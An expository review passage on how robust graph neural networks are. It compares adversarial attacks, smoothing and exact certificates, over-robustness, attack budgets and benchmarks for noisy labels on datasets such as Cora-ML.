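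A stronger attack can leave a comparison between models largely unchanged or alter it substantially. On Cora-ML with a 10% budget, an adversarially trained GCN led an ordinary one by about 5.5 points under PR-BCD and 7 points under EvA. With a 15% budget, the GAT trailed the GCN by 13 points under PR-BCD (39.9% against 52.7%) and by 28 points under EvA (9.4% against 37.7%).

EvA's advantage is also small or absent in some tests. On Amazon Computers, a co-purchase network, accuracy at a 10% budget was 60.1% under EvA and 62.0% under PR-BCD, a difference smaller than the standard deviation. In a transductive test on Cora-ML with a 20% budget, accuracies under EvA and two gradient attacks differed by at most 1.4 points. On ogbn-arxiv with a 1% budget, PR-BCD was slightly stronger, lowering accuracy to 66.3% compared with 66.9% for EvA. Akhondzadeh and colleagues then divided the test nodes into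 groups and attacked one group at a time, which lowered accuracy under EvA to 61.1% and also strengthened PR-BCD.

PR-BCD also did better than EvA in local attacks limited to a single edge. A single flip has no other flips to interact with, so the main weakness of gradients matters less. Accuracy on one node is also either 0 or 1, which gives a search nothing to guide it, so EvA has to use a margin-based loss in local attacks. EvA did better with two or more edges. With up to ten changes per node on Cora-ML, PR-BCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two. For a single edge, a tester can use brute force, since a Cora-ML node has only 2,809 possible edges.

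An attack may still be too weak even when more computing time no longer lowers accuracy. Raising the number of node pairs PR-BCD considers at once from 500 to 4 million, or giving it more steps, brought no noticeable gain, yet EvA found graphs that lowered accuracy much further within the same budget. EvA also kept improving with larger populations, so its published accuracies are probably still too high. There are more than $10^{350}$ ways to choose about 80 flips among the pairs that involve a Cora-ML test node, and EvA tries half a million of them.

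### Randomised smoothing

Since no attack can show that a better one doesn't exist, a claim of robustness needs a limit from the other side. Certificates provide it. If $c$ is the share of test nodes that a model classifies correctly with a certificate, and $a$ is its accuracy under the strongest attack found, then

$$c\ \le\ \text{true robust accuracy}\ \le\ a.$$

Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote of the model's predictions on many noisy copies of the graph, works for almost any model. Each copy loses each existing edge with probability $p_-$ and gains each absent edge with probability $p_+$. A few changes to the input graph only slightly alter the distribution of noisy copies, which limits how far they can shift the vote.

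Akhondzadeh and colleagues used $p_-=0.4$ and $p_+=0.001$ in one experiment. Suppose that with these values the correct class wins 90% of the votes, and an attacker then deletes one edge. That edge was in 60% of the copies before the deletion and is in almost none afterwards. In the worst case, the model was right on every copy with the edge, which accounts for 60 of the 90 percentage points. The other 30 came from the 40% of copies without the edge, so the model was right on three quarters of those. After the deletion, nearly all copies lack the edge, so the correct class still gets about 75% of the votes and the prediction doesn't change.

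The same argument covers $r$ deletions. All $r$ edges are missing from a share $p_-^r$ of the original copies, and the model must be right on at least half of these. If we ignore the tiny $p_+$, the vote share has to be at least

$$1-\tfrac12\,p_-^{\,r},$$

which is 80% for one deletion, 96.8% for three and 99.5% for five. Heavier noise lowers the threshold, but it also damages the graph on which the model has to vote.

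The vote share is an estimate from samples. *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026) used 10,000 noisy graphs and 95% confidence bounds. With 100 noisy graphs, even a unanimous vote would show with 95% confidence only that the true share is above 97%, which is too low to certify five deletions. A smoothing certificate therefore requires thousands of model runs and has a small chance of being wrong.

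### Exact verification

An exact method leaves no gap between the upper and lower bounds on robustness, because it either finds an attack or proves that none exists. The problem is NP-complete, so every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. Lu, Tan and Benedikt (2025) made it manageable for small graphs in *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing*.

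The tool Roblight treats every edge that the attacker may change as undecided. It calculates the lowest and highest values each feature could take, whichever of those edges change. If the predicted class wins even in the least favourable case, the prediction is safe. Roblight also checks whether the prediction has already changed on a concrete graph. If neither test is conclusive, it picks one undecided edge and repeats the procedure twice, once with the edge changed and once with it unchanged. Earlier tools translated the whole problem into constraints and passed it to a general-purpose solver.

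Lu and colleagues tested four-layer GNNs on every node of Cora with budgets of 1, 2, 5 and 10 edge deletions, a total of 10,832 problems. For a GNN that sums over neighbours, Roblight solved 10,826 of them within the limit of 300 seconds each, and the earlier tool GNNev solved 8,122. They also calculated how many deletions each prediction could withstand. A single deletion could change 580 of the 2,708 predictions, and no number of deletions could change 1,447 of them. The calculation timed out for another 17.

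These exact answers cover only edge deletions. Roblight can also handle added edges, but Lu and colleagues tested that only on small graphs such as molecules. Cora has 5,429 edges to delete and more than seven million ordered pairs of nodes that an attacker could link. Because most successful attacks add edges, withstanding every deletion is only limited evidence that a model is robust.

Exact methods for poisoning must also account for how training responds to the altered data. In *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) did this for attackers who change training labels. They used the fact that an infinitely wide network, trained with a suitable loss, behaves like a support vector machine, a simpler classifier whose solution satisfies known equations. This let them replace training with those equations and pass a single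 optimisation problem to a solver.

One experiment certified predictions against a single changed label on a two-class version of Cora-ML with 20 labelled nodes. Certified accuracy was 79.1% for APPNP, 52.8% for GraphSAGE and 22.7% for an MLP. The GNNs ranked differently on other datasets, so the experiment does not identify a generally robust architecture.

Sabanayagam and colleagues also showed that a guarantee depends heavily on whether nodes are certified separately or together. Certifying each node separately lets the attacker choose a different set of false labels for every test node, although a real poisoner has to choose one set for all of them. With four of the 20 labels changed, separate certificates covered no predictions, but a collective certificate showed that more than 40% would stay the same for each GNN compared.

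The guarantees are exact only for infinitely wide networks, though they hold with high probability for sufficiently wide ones. The computation required also rises steeply with the number of labels. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (Gosch, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the method scales only to 100 to 200 labels.

Their own method gives up exactness so that it can scale to larger graphs. It divides the training labels into $k$ groups, trains a separate GNN on each and takes a majority vote. A changed label can affect only one group, so $r$ changes can move at most $r$ votes. If 60 of 80 GNNs choose one class and 20 another, changing 19 labels cannot alter the result. On Cora-ML, splitting the labels this way left each GNN with about ten, and the vote's clean accuracy was close to 40%. Adding pseudo-labels within each group brought it back to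 roughly 70–80%. The label certificates scale to ogbn-arxiv, but a similar method for edges does not.

Certified accuracy under edge changes also has to exceed the MLP's accuracy to justify using the graph. Gosch, Chen and colleagues found that the accuracy certified by an earlier method against edge poisoning did not exceed the MLP's.

### What the bracket allows one to claim

Suppose a new defence is attacked on each of 1,000 test nodes, with up to five edge changes per node. The strongest attacks leave 62% of the nodes correctly classified, and certificates for the same model prove that 35% stay correctly classified under any attack within that limit. So 350 predictions are safe, at least 380 are wrong or can be made wrong, and the status of the other 270 is unknown. The true robust accuracy is between 35% and 62%, so a paper that reports "62% robust accuracy" is reporting only an upper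 bound.

Now suppose that attacks leave an ordinary GCN at 45%. The defence appears to be 17 points better, but its true accuracy could be as low as 35% and the GCN's as high as 45%, so the defence might be worse. If a better attack takes the GCN down to 30%, the defence is ahead by at least five points, and no future attack can reverse that. This holds even though researchers worked harder on attacking the GCN, because the defence's 35% comes from a proof.

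If an MLP scores 50%, which lies inside the defence's range, it remains unclear whether the graph is worth using. An attack that pushed the defence below 50% would show that the graph is not worth using.

An attack alone is enough to show that a model is fragile, or to compare it with a model that has a certificate. Without certificates, authors can report, for example, that a model kept 62% accuracy under named attacks with stated settings. This is a weaker claim than robustness, but it is more informative if the attacks include both gradient-based and search-based methods.

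### Why the two sides rarely meet

Few papers report upper and lower limits that bracket a model's robust accuracy. Published attacks usually change 5–25% of a graph's edges, which means hundreds of changes even on Cora-ML, whereas certificates often cover fewer than ten. Most certificates apply to a smoothed model, a vote among many GNNs or an infinitely wide network, while published attacks mostly target ordinary models. Many certificate results also count every prediction that cannot change, including wrong ones, so they do not give a lower bound on accuracy.

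*Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* is one of the few papers to report both attacks and certificates. But its certificates concern further changes to a graph that Metattack has already poisoned, so they do not bound the damage from the poisoning itself.

Comparing two defences only by their certificates has the same flaw as comparing them by one attack. Sabanayagam and colleagues note that inexact certificates are tighter for some models than others, so a higher certified accuracy may mean only that the proof method suits that model better.

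A certificate also holds only near the graph it was computed for. If it guarantees a prediction against $r$ changes, it protects a graph $d$ changes away against only $r-d$ more, and it guarantees nothing for a graph more than $r$ changes away. Akhondzadeh and colleagues exploited this with EvA, reducing the number of certified nodes. They attacked a smoothed, adversarially trained GPRGNN on Cora-ML, with certificates against three deletions. A 5% budget lowered its certified accuracy below an MLP's accuracy but left its ordinary accuracy unchanged.

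The original guarantees remained true, since the attack made far more than the three changes they covered. But an operator who checked only accuracy on labelled nodes would have missed the attack, and certificates from the clean graph would have been misleading about the altered graph. A payment network that grows every day therefore needs new certificates as it changes, and computing them by smoothing requires thousands of model runs each time.

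### Average-case robustness

The upper and lower bounds on robustness both concern the worst allowed change. Suppose an attacker can alter a node in 10,000 ways, of which one fools model A and 2,000 fool model B. Neither model is robust in the worst case, but a random change fools A once in 10,000 tries on average and B once in five. This difference matters if the changes are accidental or the attacker has to guess.

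Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024) formalised this idea in *Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks*. They define a model's expected vulnerability as the likelihood of a successful attack within a given distance of the input, and derive upper bounds on it for attacks on node features. In *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, Abbahaddou (2025) describes how the theory led to GCORN, a GCN trained to keep its weight matrices close to orthonormal. An orthonormal matrix preserves distances, so a layer that uses one does not magnify small differences between features.

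Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues present worst-case robustness as a special case of expected robustness, because the neighbourhood they consider includes the worst examples. But a low average doesn't rule out a successful attack, as model A shows, and the average depends on which changes one treats as likely. Expected robustness can rank models that all fail in the worst case, but it cannot replace either end of the bracket.

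## Which changes to a graph should a model resist?

Attacks and certificates both test a model against a set of allowed changes to a graph, and both assume that none of these changes alters the correct answer. If a change does make a different class correct for a node, a model that keeps its old prediction is wrong, yet its robustness score goes up.

In image recognition this assumption is easy to check. The attacker may change each pixel by a barely visible amount, and anyone can see that an altered picture of a cat still shows a cat. Nobody can check a graph with thousands of nodes by eye, and the smallest change is a whole edge. Most nodes in Cora-ML have fewer than three edges, so a few changes can replace all of a node's neighbours.

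In the worked example, the target starts with two neighbours at +1, and its predicted class flips once the attacker has linked it to four nodes at −1. By then most of its neighbours belong to the other class. If linked nodes usually share a class, a careful human judge might change their mind too.

### Synthetic graphs with a known best answer

Measuring how often this happens requires knowing the right answer for the altered graph. In *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023) therefore generated their own graphs with the contextual stochastic block model (CSBM), which produces random graphs with two classes of node. Each node gets its class by a coin toss and 21 features from a normal distribution around its class's mean. An edge joins each pair of nodes with probability $p=0.63\%$ if they share a class and $q=0.15\%$ if they don't. In a graph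 of 1,000 nodes, a node has on average about three neighbours of its own class and just under one of the other, as in Cora.

Anyone who knows the recipe can calculate which class is most likely for a given node. The Bayes classifier always picks that class, and no classifier has a lower expected error. Leaving out a small term for absent edges, its log-odds in favour of class 1 are

$$\log\frac{P(\text{class }1)}{P(\text{class }0)}\approx\frac{2\,\mu\cdot x}{\sigma^2}+(n_1-n_0)\ln\frac{p}{q},$$

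where $x$ holds the node's features, the class means are $\pm\mu$, $\sigma$ is the features' standard deviation, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ count the neighbours in each class. Each neighbour is worth $\ln 4.2\approx1.44$. The features favour the true class by $K^2/2$ on average, where $K$ is the distance between the class means in standard deviations. At $K=1$ they are worth about a third of a neighbour, and at $K=5$ nearly nine neighbours.

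A node with three neighbours in its own class, one in the other, and typical features at $K=1$ has log-odds of $2\times1.44+0.5\approx3.4$ in favour of its class. Adding two edges to nodes in the other class lowers this to 0.5, and adding a third lowers it to −0.9, so three added edges are enough to make the other class more likely.

Gosch and colleagues added 1,000 new nodes, one at a time, to each of ten graphs per value of $K$. They linked each new node to nodes of the opposite class and checked whether the Bayes classifier's prediction changed. The last four columns give the percentage of nodes for which the prediction changed.

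| $K$ | Best accuracy, features only (%) | Best accuracy with edges (%) | 1 edge | 3 edges | Degree | Degree + 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59.0 | 90.3 | 11.2 | 53.8 | 60.0 | 100 |
| 1 | 68.4 | 91.7 | 9.1 | 46.8 | 55.4 | 99.4 |
| 2 | 83.4 | 94.7 | 4.4 | 28.8 | 39.6 | 80.5 |
| 3 | 92.6 | 97.4 | 1.9 | 14.3 | 21.9 | 51.7 |
| 5 | 99.3 | 99.8 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 9.1 |

At $K=1$, the common local budget of degree plus two lets an attacker change the right answer for 99.4% of nodes. An attacker can often fool a GNN with fewer edges than the budget allows, so the share of successful attacks that change the right answer can be lower. The problem shrinks as the features become more informative. It has almost gone at $K=5$, but the edges also add almost nothing to accuracy at that point.

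### Over-robustness

Gosch and colleagues use the Bayes classifier as a reference $g$ and compare a model $f$ with it. If the two agree about a node on the clean graph, an altered graph can expose either of two faults in $f$:

- In an adversarial example, $g$ keeps its answer and $f$ changes its prediction.
- In an over-robust example, $g$ changes its answer and $f$ keeps its prediction.

An MLP ignores edges, so it gets a perfect score on the usual tests, but it is over-robust wherever the edges carry information that should change the answer.

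To measure over-robustness, Gosch and colleagues count the changes a model withstands at each node, divide by the node's degree and average over nodes, which gives $R(f)$. They then count only changes that leave the reference's answer alone, which gives $R(f,g)$, and report

$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

Suppose a model's prediction for the node with four edges stays the same through four changes, but the correct answer changes at the third. Then half of the model's measured robustness at that node is over-robustness.

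With a budget equal to the degree and $K=0.5$, the share for a GCN was 30.3% under a deliberately weak attack, which links the target to the nodes of the other class whose features are most like its own. Under Nettack it was 11.4%, since a strong attack tends to fool the model before the right answer changes. Under strong attacks, the models also ranked in the same order whether or not the score allowed for changes in the right answer, while under weak attacks the two rankings could be quite different. This is another reason to prefer strong attacks when comparing defences.

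Over-robustness is also fairly easy to reduce. Label propagation spreads the known training labels along the edges, and adding it to the GCN lowered the share under the weak attack from 30.3% to 20.9% without reducing test accuracy.

The distinction also clarifies whether robustness must reduce accuracy. A model that never changes its prediction within a budget of degree plus two will get many of these graphs wrong. This conflict doesn't arise if the model only has to resist changes that leave the reference's answer the same. Gosch and colleagues proved this for the classification of one new node. The Bayes classifier has neither fault, because it always agrees with the reference, and it also has the lowest clean error. The theorem assumes that the Bayes classifier is among the available models, and whether common GNNs can represent it is an open question.

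### From synthetic graphs to real ones

The CSBM has two classes, normally distributed features and independent edges, and it lacks the highly connected hubs of many real networks. Gosch and colleagues also ran experiments with a second generator that produces hubs. Deciding what counts as the right answer is a harder problem than the missing hubs.

The Bayes classifier treats the altered graph as if nobody had tampered with it. A fraudster who makes a few payments to honest customers is still a fraudster, even if an observer who trusts the payments should now think otherwise, so a bank wants its model to keep the old prediction. Gosch and colleagues consider a different case, in which someone takes over an honest user's social media account and tries to stay undetected. The account's behaviour has really changed, and a model that still classifies it as harmless is making a mistake. Whether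 a model should change its prediction when the same edges are added can therefore depend on what the classes mean.

Real datasets have no known Bayes classifier, so Gosch and colleagues could look only for indirect signs of over-robustness. They linked unseen Cora-ML papers to papers with similar features from one wrong class, and counted how many links they could add without changing a GCN's prediction. For most papers, this was several times the number of links the paper already had. For papers with a single original link, the median was above ten added links. Gosch and colleagues conjecture that the most resistant quarter of predictions are over-robust. Some of those papers may have words that identify their topic beyond doubt, in which case the GCN's prediction should not change when false citations are added.

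### Absolute and relative budgets

The averaging example shows how much the budget affects which nodes appear robust. If the target has $d$ neighbours at +1, adding $k$ edges to nodes at −1 gives it the score

$$s(k)=\frac{d+1-k}{d+1+k},$$

which turns negative at $k=d+2$. The table applies two budgets to five such nodes.

| Degree | Changes needed | Share of degree | Budget of 5 changes | Budget of 150% of degree |
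|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 300% | flips | holds |
| 2 | 4 | 200% | flips | holds |
| 5 | 7 | 140% | holds | flips |
| 10 | 12 | 120% | holds | flips |
| 20 | 22 | 110% | holds | flips |

With a fixed budget of five changes per node, high-degree nodes look robust and low-degree nodes look fragile. The order reverses when the budget is 150% of each node's degree. The model follows the same rule at every node, so the apparent robustness of high-degree nodes comes entirely from the fixed budget.

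In local attacks on real GNNs, with budgets of up to 200% of a node's degree, Mujkanovic and colleagues found that the number of changes needed to misclassify a node was usually proportional to its degree. When Zügner and colleagues allowed Nettack two more changes than the target's degree, only 0.3% of targets with one to five edges were still classified correctly, and only 5% of those with more than 100.

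An absolute budget still suits some questions. If every fake link takes an attacker the same effort, an account with 20 genuine contacts is harder to misrepresent than one with two. A relative budget measures how much of the evidence about a node the attacker must falsify, which bears more directly on whether the right answer has changed. At a relative budget of 200%, however, false edges can outnumber genuine ones by two to one, and few people would expect a model that relies on edges to stay accurate.

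### LR-BCD

A global budget lets the attacker decide how to divide the changes among nodes. In their work on adversarial training, Gosch and colleagues point out that a 5% budget on Cora-ML allows 798 changes, although the average degree is only 5.68. That counts each edge twice, once from each end, so the attacker can add or remove 399 edges, which is still 70 times the average degree. In the averaging example, adding 399 edges could change the predictions for about 100 nodes with two neighbours each, or about 200 if every new edge joined two targets from opposite classes.

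Real attacks do concentrate their changes. When Gosch and colleagues ran PR-BCD on a GCN, most of the nodes it successfully attacked had more changes than original edges, even at moderate budgets. They therefore designed LR-BCD, which also limits the changes at each node. It scores possible edge flips as PR-BCD does, then considers them from highest to lowest score, accepting each one only if it fits within the global budget and the budgets of both end nodes. LR-BCD uses this greedy selection because finding the best one under all these limits is a hard optimisation problem.

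The limit was half of a node's degree, rounded down, so an attack could make no changes to a node with one edge and one change to a node with two or three. On ogbn-arxiv, the limit was a quarter of the degree. The table shows a GCN's accuracy in per cent on unseen nodes. PR-BCD is the attack without local limits.

| Dataset | Clean graph | 10% budget, local limits | 10% budget, no local limits | 25% budget, local limits | 25% budget, no local limits |
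|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 82.5 | 59.2 | 57.4 | 48.5 | 38.0 |
| Citeseer | 72.0 | 54.7 | 51.7 | 45.3 | 38.0 |
| PubMed | 77.4 | 60.4 | 54.0 | 52.8 | 39.3 |

At a 10% budget, the per-node limits reduce the GCN's loss of 20 to 25 points by two to six points. Most of its measured fragility therefore doesn't depend on replacing whole neighbourhoods. This is consistent with the results on synthetic graphs, where adding a single edge changed the right answer for fewer than 15% of nodes but GNNs still had genuine adversarial examples. At a 25% budget, the difference grows to between seven and 14 points, so heavy rewiring of individual nodes accounts for more of the damage, although part of the difference may arise because greedy selection makes LR-BCD a weaker search.

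The choice of limits also affects what a model learns from adversarial training. On Karate Club, a small social network, a GPRGNN trained against attacks without local limits learned to almost ignore the edges, while one trained against attacks with local limits continued to use them. On Citeseer, the model trained on a given attack withstood it better than the model trained on the other attack. At a 25% budget, the model trained on LR-BCD scored 70.1% under LR-BCD and 60.9% under PR-BCD, while the one trained on PR-BCD scored 68.5% and 64.3%.

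### Added nodes and changed features

An attacker who can't edit the links between other people's accounts may still be able to open new accounts. In a node injection attack, the attacker adds nodes with features and edges of their choice but doesn't change the original nodes or edges. The budget must limit both the number of new nodes and the number of their edges. It must also limit the number of edges added to each existing node, because many fake neighbours can outweigh the genuine ones, just as rewired edges can.

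Injected nodes are often easier to spot than changed edges. According to Gosch and colleagues, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in experiments that adding nodes produced a group of nodes unusually unlike their neighbours, while changing edges hardly affected the distribution of similarity between nodes and their neighbours. An attacker can make injected nodes harder to spot by limiting how far they shift this distribution.

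Allowing feature changes raises the problem of how to weigh them against edge changes. When Zügner and Günnemann let their attack on Citeseer change words as well as edges, with the same total number of changes, it did slightly less damage than changing edges alone. They attribute this to counting both kinds of change equally, since changing one edge usually has more effect than changing one word. For an attacker who can freely rewrite their own profile, feature changes are much easier than this equal weighting assumes.

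Defences against feature changes have had little testing. Of the seven defences Mujkanovic and colleagues examined, only SVD-GCN was meant to handle such changes, and in preliminary tests it was not considerably more robust than a GCN, even against non-adaptive feature attacks. These tests also need a baseline other than an MLP, which depends entirely on features. Mujkanovic and colleagues suggest label propagation, which uses only edges and known labels.

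### The dispute over unnoticeable changes

Some researchers restrict attacks further by requiring the altered graph to look normal. Nettack includes two such tests. One fits a power law to the degrees before and after the attack and rejects the altered graph if the two fits differ detectably. It would reject 95% of pairs of samples drawn from the same distribution. The other allows the attacker to add a word to a paper only if the word often occurs alongside the paper's existing words. Without this second test, the attack added "david" to papers on neural networks and "chemical" to papers on probabilistic models.

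These tests barely hindered the attack, and the degree test barely hindered Metattack when Zügner and Günnemann applied it. They concluded that researchers should always enforce the degree test, since it makes attacks less noticeable with almost no loss of effectiveness. Mujkanovic and colleagues saw the same result as a reason to drop the test. They argued that a constraint attackers satisfy so easily is only a weak extra defence, and that the degree distribution of a whole graph has no clear connection with the class of any one node.

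A simple construction by Gosch and colleagues supports Mujkanovic and colleagues on the question of right answers. It replaces two edges, one between nodes $i$ and $j$ of class 0 and one between nodes $u$ and $v$ of class 1, with edges from $i$ to $v$ and from $u$ to $j$. Every node keeps its degree, so no test of degrees can detect the swap. Repeating the swap turns a graph in which linked nodes share a class into one in which they mostly belong to different classes.

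The tests are also poor at detecting attacks, their original purpose. Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks*, examined four of them, based on degrees, clustering and the similarity of neighbours. They used PGD to find four times as many harmful edges on Cora as the budget allowed, then chose the combination that a given test scored as least suspicious. The tests' scores fell by 64% to 100%, but the attack's effect fell by at most two percentage points. None of the tests reached statistical significance until the attacker had changed more than 10% of the edges.

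*Graph Robustness Benchmark* (2021) questions whether comparing an altered graph with the original makes sense for poisoning. A defender needs the original graph to make the comparison, and could train on that graph instead. The paper also points out that a defender who notices a shift in node degrees still can't tell which edges are false.

Jo and colleagues propose a measure that addresses this last point. They train a GNN to score how likely each edge is to be an attack, and call an attack noticeable if its edges stand out from the original ones. The measure was harder to evade than the four older tests, and removing the edges it flagged made GNNs more accurate on attacked graphs. Used this way, the scorer is a defence, so it needs testing against attackers who know how it works.

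## Do gains against noisy labels, faulty edges and distribution shift hold up?

Attackers don't cause most errors in real graphs. People mislabel nodes, databases omit links or record false ones, and a model trained on one year's data has to work on the next year's. Many papers report GNNs that handle these problems better than a GCN. These claims are in one respect easier to test than claims about attacks, because the result doesn't depend on how well someone searched for the worst case. But they can still rest on weak baselines, favorable data splits or unrealistic errors.

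With label errors, there is also no need to decide whether altering the graph has changed the right answer, because a wrong label on a training node doesn't change the true class of any test node.

### Random label errors

Researchers usually simulate label errors with uniform noise or pair noise. Both replace a true label with probability $\varepsilon$. Uniform noise picks each of the other classes equally often, while pair noise always moves a given class to the same partner class. On Cora, which has seven classes, 40% uniform noise leaves 60% of a class's labels correct and gives each wrong class under 7%. Pair noise at the same rate gives the full 40% to one wrong class, and at 50% that wrong label is as common as the correct one.

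*NoisyGL* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) compared 17 methods for noisy labels on eight datasets. Ten were designed for graphs, and the other seven came from general machine learning and were applied to a GCN with shared hyperparameters. Every method had the same splits and ten runs per setting. The noise affected training and validation labels but not test labels. An ordinary GCN scored 80.7% on Cora with clean labels, 67.9% with 40% uniform noise and 54.0% with 40% pair noise.

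The general methods hardly helped. On Cora with 30% noise of either kind, six of the seven scored within two points of the GCN, whose results had standard deviations of four to six points. The seventh, Co-teaching, scored eight to ten points lower than the GCN. Three of these methods estimate how often each class is mislabeled as each of the others. Wang and colleagues found that they typically estimated no mislabeling, because so few nodes had labels. Some of the general methods also did badly without noise. On Flickr, a social network, the loss function SCE scored 31.5% and the GCN 58.0%, though separate tuning might have narrowed that gap.

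The methods designed for graphs did better. On every dataset except Flickr, at least one of the ten consistently beat the GCN. That is an easy test to pass, because with run-to-run standard deviations of about four points and ten independent runs each, we would expect the best of ten equally good methods to beat their average by about two points by chance. None of the ten did well on all eight datasets. NRGNN, for example, clearly beat the GCN on Cora, Citeseer and DBLP (a network of authors), but not on the other five.

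A further experiment helps to explain where NRGNN works. NRGNN adds edges to the graph, so each prediction can draw on more labelled nodes. Wang and colleagues applied 30% uniform noise and grouped the unlabelled nodes by whether they had a correctly labelled neighbour, a mislabelled one or no labelled neighbour. The table gives accuracy in per cent on Cora, where nodes average about four edges, and Amazon Photo, where they average about 31.

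| Labels among the node's neighbours | GCN, Cora | NRGNN, Cora | GCN, Amazon Photo | NRGNN, Amazon Photo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct label | 80.8 | 83.1 | 92.2 | 85.6 |
| No label | 72.0 | 81.3 | 89.8 | 84.3 |
| A wrong label | 51.6 | 78.8 | 87.0 | 82.5 |

On Cora, a GCN is far less accurate on nodes with a mislabelled neighbour than on nodes with no labelled neighbour, so the edges spread the error. NRGNN nearly removes this effect. On Amazon Photo, most nodes already have enough labelled neighbours to outweigh a wrong one, and NRGNN loses accuracy in every group of nodes.

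### Do these gains repeat?

Kumar and Hemachandra (2026), in *A Label Noise Robust Algorithm for Graph Data using Neighborhood Label Distribution*, re-ran many of the same methods while testing one of their own. On Cora with 30% uniform noise, their GCN scored 84.3% and NRGNN 79.8%, whereas NRGNN scored higher than GCN in NoisyGL. Their GCN was also 13 points more accurate than the one in NoisyGL at the same noise level. They probably trained on more labelled nodes, which would leave less room for a specialised method to improve accuracy. Under 30% pair noise, NRGNN still outperformed GCN, with 78.3% against 73.8%.

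NRGNN's lead on DBLP did replicate. With NoisyGL's splits and 30% uniform noise, it scored 76.2% against the GCN's 69.7%. But Kumar and Hemachandra point out that NRGNN is about four points ahead on DBLP even when all the labels are correct. Only about 2.5 points of its 6.5-point lead therefore come from resistance to noise. Reporting only the noisy results would make the whole lead look like robustness.

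Their own method, LENS, removes suspicious labels before training a GCN. It uses entropy to measure how mixed the labels around each node are, and checks whether leaving out one neighbour lowers it. Suppose a node's four neighbours have the labels A, A, A and B, which gives an entropy of 0.56. Leaving out B lowers it to zero, while leaving out an A raises it to 0.64, so B's label looks wrong. LENS first trains a GCN on the noisy labels to fill in the missing ones, then applies this test to every training node.

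The gains over a GCN are small when noise is light and larger when it is heavy. On Cora, the voting version of LENS scored 86.8% against the GCN's 86.1% with 10% uniform noise, and 71.9% against 63.1% with 40% pair noise. It took a quarter of a second, while NRGNN took 16 seconds. Most of the correct labels that the test wrongly flags are at class boundaries, where correctly labelled nodes also have neighbours from other classes. These results come from the method's designers and average only five runs, but the pattern is plausible, since removing wrong labels can do little when there are few of them.

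### Errors that depend on the node

Uniform and pair noise give every node in a class the same chance of being mislabelled, whereas human annotators mostly mislabel ambiguous cases. *Delving into Instance-Dependent Label Noise in Graph Data* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BeGIN, a benchmark for studying errors that depend on the individual node. It has ten datasets and six kinds of noise. Besides uniform and pair noise, it includes three kinds in which the chance of an error depends on a node's neighbours, its features or a trained GNN's confidence. For the sixth, a large language model (LLM), GPT-4o-mini, labelled the nodes from their text, and its mistakes became the noisy labels. For instance, it labelled the book *Islam: A Concise Introduction* "Middle East", while the dataset's label is "World".

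Kim and colleagues then gave the other five kinds of noise the same error rate as the LLM on each dataset, so that only the pattern of errors differed. The table shows GraphSAGE's accuracy in per cent. Product-s is a network of products and History is a network of books.

| Dataset | Wrong labels | Clean labels | Uniform noise | Pair noise | LLM noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 31 | 87.0 | 73.6 | 66.5 | 70.3 |
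| WikiCS | 31 | 78.4 | 70.0 | 66.2 | 65.1 |
| Product-s | 30 | 81.6 | 76.5 | 76.0 | 65.5 |
| History | 32 | 83.2 | 82.4 | 78.8 | 66.5 |

On History, replacing a third of the labels at random lowers performance by less than one point, but the LLM's mistakes lower it by nearly 17. Random errors are spread across classes and largely cancel out in a big dataset. The LLM repeatedly mislabels the same sort of node as one of a few plausible classes, so a GNN can learn these errors as if they were a rule. As with missing features, tests with convenient random faults are a poor guide to the effect of realistic ones.

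Some of this damage may reflect different labelling conventions rather than mistakes. A book that introduces Islam could reasonably go under either heading, so a model trained on the LLM's choices can be marked wrong for a defensible answer. The experiment still matters to anyone who trains a model on labels from one source and evaluates it on labels from another.

Kim and colleagues also tested 23 models and training methods under LLM noise. They ran the same kind of random hyperparameter search for every combination of method and dataset, which makes this one of the fairer comparisons in the field. The table gives the average accuracy, in per cent, of some of the methods tested. CLNode estimates how difficult each labelled node is and trains on the easy ones first. RNCGLN combines self-attention with a loss that compares pairs of nodes, and replaces doubtful labels as it trains.

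| Model | Six homophilous datasets | Four heterophilous datasets | All ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 56.5 | 56.0 | 56.3 |
| GCN | 60.5 | 38.2 | 51.6 |
| GraphSAGE | 61.0 | 57.7 | 59.7 |
| CLNode | 62.9 | 33.7 | 51.2 |
| NRGNN | 58.7 | 51.0 | 55.6 |
| RNCGLN | – | 60.9 | – |

CLNode beats the GCN by 2.4 points on the homophilous datasets. Most of that comes from gains of about five points on two of the product networks, and it is slightly behind the GCN on History. NRGNN, which did very well on Cora under uniform noise, trails the GCN on the homophilous datasets. RNCGLN ran out of memory on four of the six datasets.

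On the heterophilous datasets, NRGNN and RNCGLN beat the GCN by 13 and 23 points, but GraphSAGE, a plain GNN from 2017 with no protection against noise, closes nearly all of the gap. A paper with only a GCN baseline would therefore make the two methods look much more successful. Among the models that could run on all ten datasets, GraphSAGE also has the best average. RNCGLN's remaining three-point lead over GraphSAGE comes from four networks of 187 to 265 web pages, where the standard deviations are five to 14 points and GraphSAGE leads on one of the four.

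### Deliberately poisoned labels

An attacker may also choose which labels to falsify. The evaluation of such attacks had faults of its own, but here they mostly made GNNs look more fragile than they are. Lingam, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2024), in *Rethinking Label Poisoning for GNNs*, identified six in earlier work:

- The validation set was much larger than the training set, for example 500 nodes against 140 on Cora-ML. A real user with that many labels would train on them.
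- Papers did not report how results varied between splits.
- They attacked only undefended models.
- They drew the same number of labelled nodes from every class, although real classes differ in size.
- They left the GNN at hyperparameters chosen for clean labels.
- They kept the validation labels clean. A defender who knew that those labels were correct could throw away the poisoned ones and train on the validation set instead.

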